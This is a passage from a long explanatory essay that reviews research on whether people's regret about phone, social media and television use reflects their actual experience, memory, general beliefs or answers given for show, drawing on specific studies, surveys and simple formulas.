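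Cho and colleagues asked people which parts of a session they regretted. In sessions longer than ten minutes, the regretted parts near the end were mostly recommended posts and videos. This fits the idea that sessions get worse towards the end, but the study measured regret rather than enjoyment. A person may regret the fortieth minute of funny videos because they had already been watching for so long, even if the videos were still funny.

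Guo and colleagues also compared regret across sessions with different purposes. Average regret was 2.87 when people opened an app to communicate with someone and did nothing else, 3.02 when they opened it to communicate but also did other things, and 3.95 when they opened it to browse social media. If people judged a session mainly by its last part, those who drifted from messages into the feed should have regretted it nearly as much as those who came for the feed, but they regretted it only slightly more than people who stuck to messages. This is suggestive at best, because a single screenshot of anything else put a session in the middle group, whether it came first or last. Guo and colleagues think that people who had done what they came to do may have felt satisfied with the whole session.

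A proper test would need ratings during the session and a rating of the whole session afterwards. Researchers used this design in *Exploring Peak-end Effects in Player Affect Through Hearthstone*, where 26 people played two rounds of an online card game. The researchers tracked the players' feelings through self-reports and facial expressions, and the players described their emotions again 24 hours later. A card game ends when somebody wins, but a feed has no set end, so a study of feeds would also have to record why each person stopped.

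### Do people regret longer sessions more?

Regret rises with the length of a session, but not by much. In the 1,445 sessions that Ahmed and colleagues recorded, length had a correlation of 0.20 with regret and accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation. The gap between intended and actual use had a correlation of 0.48 with regret and accounted for about 23 per cent. Adding length to a model that already included this gap hardly improved its predictions of regret.

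Half of those sessions lasted between 19 seconds and 5.2 minutes, so the correlation mainly reflects differences between seconds and minutes and provides little evidence about the difference between one hour and two. People can also regret short sessions. One participant in Cho and colleagues' study regretted going back to Facebook after about five minutes and finding nothing new. Regret over visits like this would weaken any relation between regret and length.

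Other studies disagree about whether length matters. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Lukoff and others studied 86,402 sessions of app use and found that a session's length did not predict how meaningful or problematic it felt, but opening the app out of habit did. Guo and colleagues found that length still predicted regret after they allowed for people's intentions and activities. The two studies used different questions, which may partly explain the disagreement, since a person can find a session meaningless without regretting it.

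### Why regret might count the minutes

There is a simple reason why regret could depend on length when ratings of enjoyment do not. Suppose a session gives an average enjoyment of $a$ per minute for $T$ minutes, and the person would otherwise have done something worth $b$ per minute. Her loss is

$$L = (b - a)\,T.$$

The student from the first section lost 60 point-minutes by scrolling for a hundred minutes instead of phoning her friend. If she had scrolled for ten minutes, she would have lost only 6. An enjoyment rating that neglects duration would be the same for both sessions, because it depends only on $a$. If her best alternative was the novel, which she would have enjoyed less than scrolling, she lost nothing, however long she scrolled.

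On this account, regret should rise with session length when people have something better to do and otherwise stay flat. A sample that mixes the two cases would show a weak overall relation, as Ahmed and colleagues' sample does. Their comparison of night and day sessions does not show whether each extra minute added more regret at night. The formula also assumes that the alternative is worth the same every minute, which is doubtful for sleep because losing the first ten minutes may do almost no harm.

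People may not need to work out $b$. Someone who intends to scroll for ten minutes has already decided roughly when something else becomes more worthwhile, so she only has to notice that she has passed that point. This would explain why the gap between intended and actual use predicts regret better than length does. For example, a two-hour film watched as planned is long but leaves no such gap.

Some of the effect of length on regret may come from the way researchers ask about regret. Fredrickson and Kahneman supposed that people would take duration into account if something drew their attention to it, and all three studies of phone use did so. Ahmed and colleagues asked about time on the same form as regret. Cho and colleagues showed participants a timeline of the session, which they had to scroll through if it lasted more than five minutes. Guo and colleagues showed participants the screenshots,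 taken every five seconds, or about 120 for a ten-minute session. People who look back on an evening without these reminders may give its length less weight.

### How well do people know how long they spent?

People can only regret the length of a session if they have some idea of it, and that idea is often wrong. The German students described earlier gave general estimates of their YouTube sessions that were about twice as long as the times they later reported. People who lose track of time during a session would presumably underestimate it instead. The same person can make both errors, because people base general estimates on an impression of their habits but judge last night's session by what they remember of it.

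Ahmed and colleagues asked people to compare the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). The average answer was 4.19, so on average people felt their sessions had lasted about as long as they intended. The researchers did not ask for estimates in minutes, so these answers cannot show how far people misjudged the time.

In the interviews, some participants knew they were running over and carried on anyway, including one who kept scrolling with a deadline approaching. Others noticed only afterwards how much time had gone. Ahmed and colleagues call both of these time blindness, but they have different implications for memory. A person who watches the time pass has already felt some of the downside during the session, so a rating taken then might have shown it. Someone who finds out afterwards has learned something her momentary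 ratings could not have reflected, so her later judgment may be better informed.

### What these studies can show about memory

None of the three studies of phone use recorded how people felt from minute to minute, so none can measure a memory-experience gap. Guo and colleagues did ask participants for their reason each time they opened an app during a sampled session, with options such as getting information, communicating and having no specific goal. Over 3,946 app sessions, people most regretted those they had begun without a goal, followed by those in which they wanted to browse social media. They least regretted sessions meant for getting something done.

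This is stronger evidence about intentions than the gap Ahmed and colleagues measured, because participants stated their purpose before the session and could not adjust it to fit their regret. But the prompt itself may have affected regret, since someone who had to admit she had no reason to open Instagram may be more likely to regret it in the evening.

The screenshots and timelines also helped participants remember what they had looked at, and Guo and colleagues waited until the evening because they thought people needed time to compare a session with its alternatives. The ratings are therefore probably closer to a well-informed person's judgment than to unaided memory. That makes them more useful for learning what people would want on reflection, but less useful for learning how memory distorts people's judgment of an ordinary evening. Cho and colleagues instead withdrew the question after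 five minutes to capture only immediate regret.

Participants in this study regretted at least part of 1,079 of the 4,069 sessions they judged (26.5 per cent). In 60 per cent of these, they regretted only some of what they had done, such as drifting to the news tab after answering a message in KakaoTalk. A single rating of the whole session would have combined the message and the news. Participants had a timeline in front of them when they made these distinctions, so it is unclear whether they would have made them from memory.

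Some regret may not depend on memory. Participants told Ahmed and colleagues that they most regretted using social media to put off an unwanted task, and that they had known at the time that they were avoiding it. If they were right, their regret began with the session, and they would probably have reported it if asked halfway through. But they said this in interviews after the study, while looking at a dashboard of their own regret ratings, so their claim to have known at the time is also a retrospective judgment.

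## Is a general verdict on media harsher than a verdict on one evening?

The phone studies asked people to judge particular sessions, often with a record in front of them, but many opinions about media are more general. The student in the example gave her evening a 0 in the diary, yet a month later she agreed that social media is mostly a waste of her time. Large American time-use surveys offer some evidence that general judgments are harsher than judgments of particular occasions, at least for television.

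### Television in general and television last night

*Measuring Social Well Being (SWB) in Real Time* (Robinson and Tracy, 2015) compares three national surveys. In 1975, about 2,000 people rated how much they enjoyed each of 22 activities in general, from 0 ("dislike a great deal") to 10 ("enjoy a great deal"). They gave television 5.9. In 1985, interviewers asked 2,538 other people to go through everything they had done the day before and rate each activity on the same scale. They gave television 7.8.

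Robinson and Tracy suggest that people may believe that "most TV programs are a waste of time" and still think that "the programs I saw last night were pretty good". This is a guess, because both surveys asked about enjoyment, not whether the time was wasted. Both opinions could also be right, since viewers choose what to watch and last night's programmes should therefore suit them better than most of what is on.

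The ratings of other activities help to show what else may have been going on.

| Activity | In general, 1975 | In the diary, 1985 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing sports | 6.5 | 9.2 | +2.7 |
| Films and plays | 6.5 | 8.5 | +2.0 |
| Television | 5.9 | 7.8 | +1.9 |
| Reading books | 7.0 | 8.3 | +1.3 |
| Reading newspapers | 7.1 | 7.8 | +0.7 |
| Paid work | 8.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Looking after children | 8.9 | 6.9 | −2.0 |

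People rated television higher in their diaries than in general, but they did the same for most leisure activities, while they rated paid work and child care lower. The lower diary rating for child care fits Schwarz's remark that parents can admit to a bad evening with their children but not to a general lack of enjoyment. Robinson and Tracy suggest that people may express general satisfaction with work because they are glad to have a job at all, whereas in the diary they record the day's annoyances. A bad reputation could similarly explain television's higher diary rating, but not the even larger gain for sports, which most people approve of.

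Sports probably gained because different people were answering. Anyone could rate sports in general, including people who hate them, but only people who had played the day before could rate them in the diary. Robinson and Tracy raise this possibility for sports, church and films. It applies to television too, though there is a limit to how much it can explain. Suppose that opinion did not change between the two surveys. Suppose also that a share $p$ of people watched television on the diary day and would have rated it 7.8 in general as well, while everyone else would have given it $x$. Then

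$$7.8\,p + x\,(1-p) = 5.9.$$

If 60 per cent watched, non-viewers would have had to rate television at about 3, which is possible. If 75 per cent watched, non-viewers would have had to rate it at 0.2, and if more than 76 per cent watched, even a zero from every non-viewer would not have been low enough. Robinson and Tracy describe television as the most time-consuming free activity of the period, so the share who watched was probably high, and differences between viewers and non-viewers probably explain only part of the gap. But opinion may well have changed in ten years, and the surveys cannot rule this out because they sampled different people.

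Television did much worse in later diaries. Between 2010 and 2013, the American Time Use Survey asked 36,088 people to rate, from 0 to 6, how happy, sad, stressed, tired and in pain they had felt during three randomly chosen activities from the previous day. Robinson and Tracy combined these ratings into one score by subtracting the four bad feelings from happiness and adding 4. Television scored 2.6, against an average of 3.4 for all activities. It had the lowest score of the nine free-time activities, and ranked between grocery shopping (2.8) and laundry (2.5).

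This does not show that people had come to enjoy television less. The score falls as much for an extra point of tiredness as for a lost point of happiness, and people often watch television because they are tired. Robinson and Tracy warn that the surveys' methods differ too much to support conclusions about trends. But the later diaries show that people don't always judge yesterday's viewing favourably, and that their judgment depends on which feelings the question covers. Robinson and Tracy also cite earlier work by Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi, which suggested that television was not much less enjoyable than other activities but scored worse on challenge and alertness. A viewer who wants challenge and alertness from her free time could enjoy every programme and still have a low opinion of television.

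### How beliefs stand in for feelings

General and specific answers can also differ because people draw on different kinds of knowledge to give them. *Belief and Feeling* (Robinson and Clore, 2002), a review of how people report their emotions, distinguishes an emotion felt on a particular occasion from a general belief about emotion. "I laughed at the video of the goat" reports an emotion of the first kind, while "scrolling is depressing" is a general belief.

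People need such beliefs because they remember feelings poorly. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, describe how the way a person judges her feelings about an experience changes over time. During the experience, she can notice how she feels. Soon afterwards the feeling is gone, but she can relive it fairly accurately by recalling details of the occasion, which is why diaries of the previous day come close to ratings made in the moment. Once the details fade, she infers how she felt from her beliefs about experiences of that kind. Asking how she usually feels has the same effect, even if the last occasion was an hour ago, because it discourages her from thinking of any one occasion.

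People use the same general knowledge to predict how they will feel, and they choose partly based on these predictions. Schwarz and Xu conclude that forecasts, choices and general memories will tend to agree even when all of them are wrong about the experience. A person will take the agreement as a sign that she knows what she likes. Researchers can make the same mistake if they treat consistent answers as evidence of accuracy.

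Schwarz and Xu illustrate this with cars. They asked students to predict, on a scale from 0 to 6, how strongly they would feel each of ten positive emotions while driving a BMW, a Honda Accord or a Ford Escort. Car owners answered about their own cars, some about driving in general and some about one recent drive. The table gives average ratings. The owners' averages are statistical estimates based on the value of the car.

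| Who answered, and about what | BMW | Honda Accord | Ford Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 students, prediction | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 91 university employees, how they usually feel | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 80 web users, how they usually feel | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 78 university employees, latest drive to work | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 79 web users, last drive of 20 minutes or more | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 42 web users, last drive just for fun | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

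Drivers of expensive cars reported enjoying driving more in general than drivers of cheap cars did, as the students predicted. On their latest ordinary drive, the value of the car made no reliable difference to their enjoyment. The purpose of the trip mattered much more, with average enjoyment of 3.1 for drives to a leisure activity and 2.1 for drives to work. Schwarz and Xu argue that a question about driving one's car makes people think of the car, whereas on the road they think about traffic, work or the children in the back seat. On a drive for fun, they notice the car, so its value affects their enjoyment again.

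The comparison has a weakness, because people who gave general answers named their car before rating their feelings, while people who rated one drive named it afterwards. Those giving general answers may therefore have had the car in mind partly because they had just named it. This fits Schwarz and Xu's claim that the car matters when people are thinking about it, but makes it harder to tell how much the word "usually" contributed.

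If the same thing happens with media, a question about social media will make people think of the app and what they believe about it, while during a session they mostly think about the videos. The student may then call the app a waste of time without recalling anything she watched on it. People could also think about these beliefs during a session, as drivers think about the car on a drive for fun. Someone who catches herself scrolling again and thinks "what a waste" may feel worse at that moment.

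In this account, a general verdict is harsher than the experience only when the person's belief about the activity is harsher too. The drivers' general verdicts were kinder than their reports of ordinary trips, whatever they drove. In *Global Reports of Well-Being Overestimate Aggregated Daily States of Well-Being*, people gave higher ratings to both positive and negative emotions when judging life in general than in their daily reports. General questions thus seem to exaggerate both good and bad feelings rather than consistently bias people towards regret.

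Beliefs may also affect reports of particular feelings. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) uses the term semantic infusion for cases where people's general beliefs about themselves shape their reports of an emotion. Its three studies, with 69, 37 and 44 participants, found that it mattered whether people judged quickly or slowly. A rating of one evening is therefore probably closer to the experience than a general verdict, but it may not be free of belief.

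### Indulging with and without a reason

Cars have a good reputation, so a closer comparison for media is a pleasure that people think they ought to have earned. In *Do We Really Need a Reason to Indulge?* (2009), Xu and Schwarz compared what people expect to feel when they indulge themselves, what they feel at the time and what they say they usually feel. Across their three studies, they surveyed hundreds of college students, according to the university's press release, *Guilty pleasure?* (2009).

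In the first study, Xu and Schwarz found that people expected to have more negative and fewer positive feelings if they indulged without a reason than with one. But when people reported how they felt the last time they indulged, having had a reason made no difference.

In the second study, people indulged either as a reward for working hard or as a consolation for doing badly. They expected the consolation to feel worse, but reports people gave while indulging showed no such difference. This evidence is stronger than the first study's because the reports did not depend on memory.

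In the third study, people reported how they usually felt when they indulged with and without a reason. Their answers matched the expectations in the first study, so they remembered a general difference that had not shown up on particular occasions. Schwarz and Xu explain that people focus on reasons when they consider having an expensive meal, but on the food when it arrives.

If the findings carry over, a student who watches videos instead of writing an essay will enjoy them about as much as one who has a reason to watch, such as having just handed the essay in. But she will later say that watching videos when she should be working generally feels bad. Her general memory would then be wrong about her enjoyment, though she might still be right that she should have been writing, since the studies measured feelings and did not ask whether people would rather have done something else. Guo and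 colleagues found that people most regretted the app sessions they had begun without a goal, which suggests that a lack of purpose can increase regret about a particular session even if it doesn't reduce the pleasure.

Having a reason to indulge may still affect enjoyment for some people. *Who needs a reason to indulge?* (Petersen et al., 2018) reports four studies in which the effect depended on self-control. People with a lot of self-control were happier after an indulgent purchase if they had a reason for it, while people with little self-control were happier without one. In a mixed group, these effects could cancel out and leave no average difference, as in Xu and Schwarz's studies. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Petersen and colleagues measured happiness after a purchase. But if they are right, the belief that unearned pleasures feel worse is true of some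 people, and a general memory that agrees with it is not always mistaken.

### What people expect from Facebook

People can also think better of media than their experience warrants. *Facebook's emotional consequences* (Sagioglou and Greitemeyer, 2014) reports three studies of mood and Facebook use. In the first, the longer people had been active on Facebook, the worse their mood was afterwards. Since people in a low mood might stay longer, the second study was an experiment, and it found that Facebook activity made people's mood worse. People also expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse.

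In a passage quoted by TheJournal.ie, the researchers write that people judged Facebook less meaningful, less useful and "more of a waste of time" than browsing the internet, and that this judgment then lowered their mood. If so, people judged the time wasted soon enough for it to affect how they felt after the session, not only when they remembered it later. The effect could also run the other way, since people who feel low for some other reason may judge what they have just done more harshly.

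Other research supports the fall in mood but not necessarily this explanation of it. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, in *Facebook Use Predicts Declines in Subjective Well-Being in Young Adults*, texted people five times a day for two weeks and found that Facebook use predicted declines in how they felt. *Passive Facebook usage undermines affective well-being* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment and an experience-sampling study. Both found that people felt worse over time when they used Facebook passively, which usually means looking at other people's posts without contributing. The experience-sampling study traced the decline to envy, which is different from a judgment that the time was wasted, though the two could occur together. These studies are about mood after Facebook use, so they do not replicate the finding that people forecast it wrongly.

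None of this shows that Facebook was unpleasant to use. A person may enjoy a session and feel flat when it ends. Ratings made during the session would then differ from one made just after it, even without any error of memory.

The forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people rely on one set of beliefs for everything. If the belief that Facebook is a waste of time shaped both general memories and predictions, people should expect little from their next visit, but Sagioglou and Greitemeyer found that they expected to feel better. One possible explanation is that people hold two separate beliefs, that Facebook is a poor use of time and that it will cheer them up. They would think of the first when answering a survey about Facebook, and of the second when they are bored and holding a phone. On many visits, they may also open the app out of habit, without predicting how they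 will feel.

### Asking the same people both questions

In the television surveys, general and specific ratings came from different people, and the studies of phone sessions measured regret only about particular occasions. Naab and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison for online media by asking the same students for both general estimates and reports on particular occasions. But they asked how much time the students had spent, not whether it had been worthwhile.

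Even so, their results suggest one way a general verdict could become too harsh. The students' general estimates for YouTube implied sessions twice as long as their actual ones. Someone who overestimates her sessions this much will double the loss in the simple formula for regret given earlier, even if she judges each minute correctly.

A direct test would ask the same users to rate both their scrolling in general and several particular evenings on the same scale. Researchers could then compare each person's general rating with the average of their evening ratings, so it would not matter that only some people had used the app on a given day. Schwarz (2011) discusses several survey features that could still distort this comparison in *Why Researchers Should Think "Real-Time"*.

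- People avoid repeating themselves to the same questioner. When two questionnaires that seemed to come from different researchers asked about happiness and satisfaction with life, the answers correlated at 0.95. When both questions were in one questionnaire, the correlation fell to 0.75. Users might likewise give different general and specific answers because they assume that the researcher wants two different things.
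- People infer from the period in a question what kind of event it is about. Asked about irritation over the last six months, they think of major annoyances, and asked about yesterday, they think of minor ones. A general question about wasted time may similarly bring to mind the night when someone scrolled until three, while a question about last night covers ten idle minutes.
- People rate an experience against others that come to mind. Schwarz expects someone who rates a single remembered episode to compare it with extreme ones, and someone who rates many episodes in a day to compare each with the moderate ones she has just rated. An ordinary evening might therefore look more wasteful among a day's ratings than it would alone.
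- A mildly embarrassing answer may become more embarrassing with repetition. Schwarz suggests that someone might be willing to say once that she doesn't enjoy being with her spouse right now, but not several times in a row. A user who has to report a wasted session every evening for two weeks may start to soften her answers.

Schwarz offers the third and fourth as conjectures that researchers had yet to test, and he does not discuss social media. The third would make ratings of particular evenings harsher, while the fourth would make them milder. To reduce these problems, researchers could ask the general question some weeks before the diaries, under another study's name, and keep the diaries anonymous.

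If general verdicts still turned out harsher than the average verdict on a single evening, memory and belief would not be the only possible reasons, because some losses add up only over many evenings. A student who watches videos instead of practicing guitar for half an hour loses little on any one night and can reasonably rate each evening as fine. After a year she still can't play, and if she wanted to learn, she has a reason to call the year's viewing a waste that she did not have on any single night.

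## How much regret about screen time comes from what others think of it?

Someone who has often heard that screens waste time may judge or describe her own evenings online more harshly. She may enjoy a video less because she feels she ought to be doing something else. She may enjoy it at the time but remember it as worse, since people rely on their beliefs when they can no longer recall their feelings. Or she may remember it fondly but still tell a researcher it was a waste because she expects him to approve.

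Suppose the student from the first section would average $e$ points over her evening if she had no opinion about phones. Her opinion takes $a$ points off her enjoyment at the time, another $b$ off her memory of it, and another $c$ off the answer she gives. If she rates her feelings honestly during the evening, those ratings average $e - a$, and her later answer is $e - a - b - c$. Leaving aside everything else that affects memory, such as a dull ending, the memory-experience gap is

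$$(e - a - b - c) - (e - a) = -(b + c).$$

The lost enjoyment $a$ cancels out. A study that compares ratings during an evening with a rating afterwards will therefore miss any pleasure she lost at the time, and it cannot separate a distorted memory from an answer meant to please. Researchers have to change people's opinion before they start watching to measure $a$, and change who sees the answer or the consequences of giving a false one to measure $c$.

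### Reading that leisure is wasteful

The belief that leisure is wasteful is sometimes correct, which is presumably how many people come to hold it. In *Viewing leisure as wasteful undermines enjoyment*, Tonietto, Malkoc and colleagues (2021) gave 153 students a list of circumstances and asked when leisure felt wasteful. Sixty-eight per cent ticked "when I'm procrastinating" and 64 per cent "when I should be working", but only 20 per cent ticked knowing that other people, such as their friends, were working. Most of the students thus had their own obligations in mind, though people may not notice how much they compare themselves with others. Tonietto and colleagues suggest that people learn the belief from cases where leisure interferes with obligations, then apply it to leisure that does them no harm. They add that feeling short of time may strengthen the belief, as may the status people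 gain by looking busy.

To test whether believing that leisure is wasteful reduces enjoyment, the researchers changed that belief. In their third study, 458 students read an article made to look like it came from the *New York Times* and judged how well written it was. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of four versions. One described leisure as wasteful, one used the same text with "unproductive" in place of "wasteful", one described leisure as productive, and one was about coffee makers. The students then watched a compilation of funny cat videos during what they thought was a break from the study, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they enjoyed it and how much fun it was. The fourth study repeated the procedure with 351 students and a new article, which argued that leisure is wasteful and that this is why it does people good.

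| Article the students read | Average enjoyment, third study | Average enjoyment, fourth study |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure is wasteful | 55.1 | – |
| Leisure is unproductive | 53.9 | – |
| Leisure is wasteful, and that is good | – | 59.2 |
| Leisure is productive | 63.0 | – |
| Coffee makers | 63.8 | 67.1 |

The evidence from the third study is borderline when the groups are compared two at a time. Researchers conventionally want the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the articles had no effect, to be below 0.05. It was 0.053 for the "wasteful" article against the one on coffee makers and 0.086 against the "productive" article. For the "unproductive" article, the same comparisons gave 0.026 and 0.045. The study had enough students to reliably detect a somewhat larger difference, so a small real effect would be expected to give results near the threshold. Together,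 the two unfavourable articles lowered enjoyment by about nine points compared with the other two, a difference that would be much less likely if the articles had no effect (p < 0.01).

Another possible explanation for the third study's result is that students who had just read that leisure is bad guessed what the researchers wanted and rated the video lower to please them. The fourth study addressed this by having students read praise for wasting time, which gave them no obvious reason to play down their enjoyment. Their ratings were still eight points lower than those of students who read about coffee makers (p = 0.016). This is good evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because it is hard to make "wasteful" sound positive and some students may have taken the word as a hint anyway. The researchers also preregistered the third study but not the fourth.

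The eight-point drop is small, only about a quarter of the standard deviation, because ratings differed so much from student to student. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen student from the coffee group would have enjoyed the video more than one from the other group about 57 times in 100. But the students had read only one short article, whereas many people have heard the same opinion since childhood. The students also had nothing more useful to do in the laboratory during the video, so the drop cannot reflect a real opportunity cost. A supplementary study found the same drop when 189 students played Tetris.

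Students who read that leisure is productive did not enjoy the video more than students who read about coffee makers. Those who read that leisure is wasteful or unproductive reported weaker positive feelings but not stronger negative ones, so they seem to have had less fun without feeling guilty. Tonietto and colleagues suspect that people who think about better uses of their time become less absorbed in what they are doing, but they did not test this.

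The same pattern appears outside the laboratory, though the evidence about its cause is weaker. A few days after Halloween, 302 American adults reported what they had done and how much they had enjoyed it. Among people who had done something mainly for fun, such as going to a party or a haunted house, each standard deviation of stronger belief that leisure is wasteful was associated with 3.6 points less enjoyment on a 100-point scale. The belief had no reliable relation to enjoyment among those who had taken children trick-or-treating or handed out sweets, activities that also serve a purpose. In another survey, of 199 students, the belief correlated at −0.16 with enjoyment of television, relaxing, hobbies and time with friends, but had no reliable correlation with enjoyment of exercise and meditation.

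These surveys cannot show whether the belief or the lower enjoyment came first. Among the students, the belief also had a correlation of 0.33 with depression, and someone who is depressed may both enjoy television less and see less point in it. The students reported how much they enjoyed each activity on average, so the belief may have affected their memory rather than the experience. But if Tonietto and colleagues are right, a bad reputation reduces enjoyment most for leisure without a purpose, such as aimless scrolling.

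In all of these studies, people rated their enjoyment afterwards. The students in the experiments did so just after the video, too soon to have forgotten much, so I read the drop mostly as lost enjoyment ($a$) and only in small part as distorted memory ($b$). Ratings made during the video would settle this. If enjoyment really did drop, culture affects momentary ratings too. Two people could watch the same videos, report honestly from minute to minute and end up with different totals because one of them grew up in a family that despised television. The sum of momentary feelings would then not fully correct for prejudice in people's memories, because it would already contain some of that prejudice.

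### From television guilt to talk of addiction

Unease about screen time is much older than the smartphone. Gary Steiner's survey of American viewers, *The People Look at Television* (1963), recorded it when most households had only recently bought a set. Viewers who feel this unease about television are judging that the hours were worth little. Today people also describe heavy phone use as an addiction, which implies that the person could not have stopped.

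The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood published two studies of American Instagram users in 2025, examining how well the word "addicted" fits them and how it affects those who apply it to themselves. According to Nautilus, the first study recruited 380 adults who resembled the American population and used the app at least once a month. They answered questions about symptoms such as withdrawal and conflict with the rest of their lives. According to Particle News, 18 per cent of users at least partly agreed that they were addicted and 5 per cent strongly agreed, but only about 2 per cent reported symptoms consistent with a possible addiction. If these figures are right, most of the people who thought they were addicted were wrong, at least by the clinical criteria that Anderson and Wood used.

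It is unclear how far the news media are responsible for this. Anderson and Wood counted American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024. According to Particle News, they found 4,383 with the phrase "social-media addiction" and 50 with "social-media habit". But a count of articles doesn't show where readers got their beliefs, and journalists may write "addiction" because their readers already use the word.

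The word "addiction" also has harmful effects. Science Media Centre Spain's research summary, *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), says that people who overestimate their addiction find it harder to control themselves and feel guiltier. According to the press release carried by Nature Asia (2025), they also blame both themselves and the platform more for their excessive use. Neither guilt nor blame is quite the same as regret. But someone who believes she has an addiction is unlikely to see a forty-minute session as a choice, and she might count it as another lapse where someone else would count it as a rest.

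Türkkan and Yücel (2026), in *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, point out that the major classification systems do not recognise smartphone addiction as a separate disorder and that researchers dispute whether problems with phones count as behavioural addictions at all. They use "addiction" only when reporting other people's terms, including how their 28 interviewees described themselves.

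Labeling an app addictive may make regret worse in a way that is hard to classify as bias. Someone who reads that Instagram is addictive might conclude that there is no point in trying to stop, scroll for longer and lose more sleep. Her regret would be accurate, because she did lose sleep, but it would also depend on an exaggerated belief she got from her reading.

### What people hide, and from whom

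People can also edit an answer to suit the listener without changing their own opinion of the evening. Knowing what they would rather keep to themselves helps in working out which way they edit. Togans and McConnell (2025) asked students in two studies, and adults with an average age of 38 in a third, to name a guilty pleasure, defined as something a person enjoys while feeling bad about enjoying it. About a quarter of the answers were food, slightly fewer were television, films or YouTube, and about one in twenty were social media.

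People rated how likely they were to be comfortable discussing this pleasure and indulging in it around different people, from 1 (not likely at all) to 7 (very likely).

| Company | 74 students | 283 students | 202 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (in private) | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| A close friend | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| A sibling | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| A parent | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| A grandparent | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
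| An acquaintance | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| A stranger | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The ratings fall steadily as the company becomes less familiar, apart from the adults' low rating for grandparents, many of whom may have died. Some of the fall may not come from a wish to hide the pleasure. The question combined talking about the pleasure with indulging in it, and few people would want to watch reality television with a stranger even if they were proud of it. The participants had also chosen a pleasure they felt bad about, so the ratings do not describe ordinary viewing.

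The studies also distinguish guilt from embarrassment. People feel guilt when they break their own standards, even if nobody is watching, while embarrassment depends on what an audience might think. On a scale from 1 to 9, average ratings across the three studies were 4.0 to 4.6 for guilt and 3.5 to 4.1 for embarrassment, though the two were too close to tell apart in the second study. Amusement was stronger than both, at 5.2 to 5.5, so people mostly liked their guilty pleasures.

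In the second study, students who felt more embarrassment were less willing to indulge in front of any of the audiences (the correlation was −0.31 for acquaintances), but embarrassment was unrelated to indulging alone. Guilt had a weak negative correlation with indulging alone (−0.12) and none with indulging in company. The details did not replicate well among the older adults, but when Togans and McConnell pooled the two studies, embarrassment still predicted less sharing with every audience and had no reliable relation to indulging in private.

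If these results carry over to evenings online, much of the bad feeling would remain even in complete privacy, because people would judge themselves by their own standards. But those standards can come from other people. A student who feels guilty about watching television alone may well have adopted her parents' standard as her own. Making answers private would remove the embarrassment but not the guilt, so it can measure only one of the ways others affect regret.

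A researcher is usually a stranger, and strangers are at the bottom of the table. A survey respondent can protect her image by understating how much she watches, which also leaves her with less to regret. Or she can admit to three hours of reality television and call it a waste of time to show that she has better taste than her viewing suggests, in which case she states more regret than she feels. She might also deny wasting any time because she doesn't want to appear weak-willed. The sign of $c$ in the formula is therefore uncertain, and researchers have to measure it.

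### Three ways to find answers given for show

The simplest method is to vary how private the answer is. Researchers could randomly assign some people to tell an interviewer whether they had wasted the previous evening and others to answer the same question alone, on an anonymous form. If 70 per cent of the interviewed group and 55 per cent of the anonymous group said yes, the 15-point difference would estimate how many people say so only because they are talking to an interviewer. Where a study needs interviews, researchers can at least choose an interviewer with no power over the participants. Türkkan and Yücel had students interviewed by a psychologist who taught none of them and had no say in their grades, but she still sat opposite them and recorded what they said.

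People may not trust a promise of anonymity, but a list experiment doesn't depend on that trust. One randomly chosen group reads four harmless statements, such as "I drank coffee yesterday", and says only how many are true. Another group reads the same four and a fifth, "I wasted time on my phone yesterday". Nobody can tell whether a particular person in the second group counted the phone statement, unless she answers zero or five. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of how many people did. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.4, about 60 per cent counted it. If 75 per cent say yes when asked directly, about 15 per cent of people are probably saying so to make a good impression.

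This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each group, and counts that typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 12 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about three points. An exaggeration of 15 points would be barely detectable, so a list experiment on wasted time would need several thousand people. The experiment would also detect only insincere answers. Someone who has come to believe that she wasted the evening, because everyone says that phones waste time, will count the statement as true.

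Researchers can also attach money to an answer, so that people lose something by answering falsely. If someone says she would gladly give up an app, a researcher can offer to pay her to do it.

### Wishing that an app had never been invented

The best-known survey worth testing this way is the 2024 Harris Poll of young Americans. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Will Johnson, the polling company's chief executive, describe it in *What does Gen Z really think about social media?* in The Salt Lake Tribune. They asked a nationally representative sample of 1,006 adults aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented.

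| Product | Wish it had never been invented |
|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 50% |
| TikTok | 47% |
| Snapchat | 43% |
| Facebook | 37% |
| Instagram | 34% |
| Smartphones | 21% |
| Messaging apps | 19% |
| Netflix | 17% |
| The internet | 17% |
| YouTube | 15% |

Haidt and Johnson call this "the ultimate test of regret versus gratitude" and compare social media with cigarettes, which most smokers say they regret taking up. But the figures are a poor measure of regret about wasted time. People can easily lose an evening to YouTube or Netflix, yet these have some of the lowest figures on the list. If respondents had mainly been thinking of lost hours, both figures would probably be much higher.

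The question also differs from one about the respondent's own life. Sixty per cent of the sample said that social media has a negative impact on society, while 52 per cent said that it had benefited them personally and 29 per cent that it had hurt them. A person can be glad to have an account and still wish the platform didn't exist, for the sake of others. The percentages also appear to cover the whole sample, so some of those who want X gone may never have used it and so have no time there to regret. And people can tell a pollster that they would be happy to live without TikTok without having to give it up.

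### What people give up to be rid of an app

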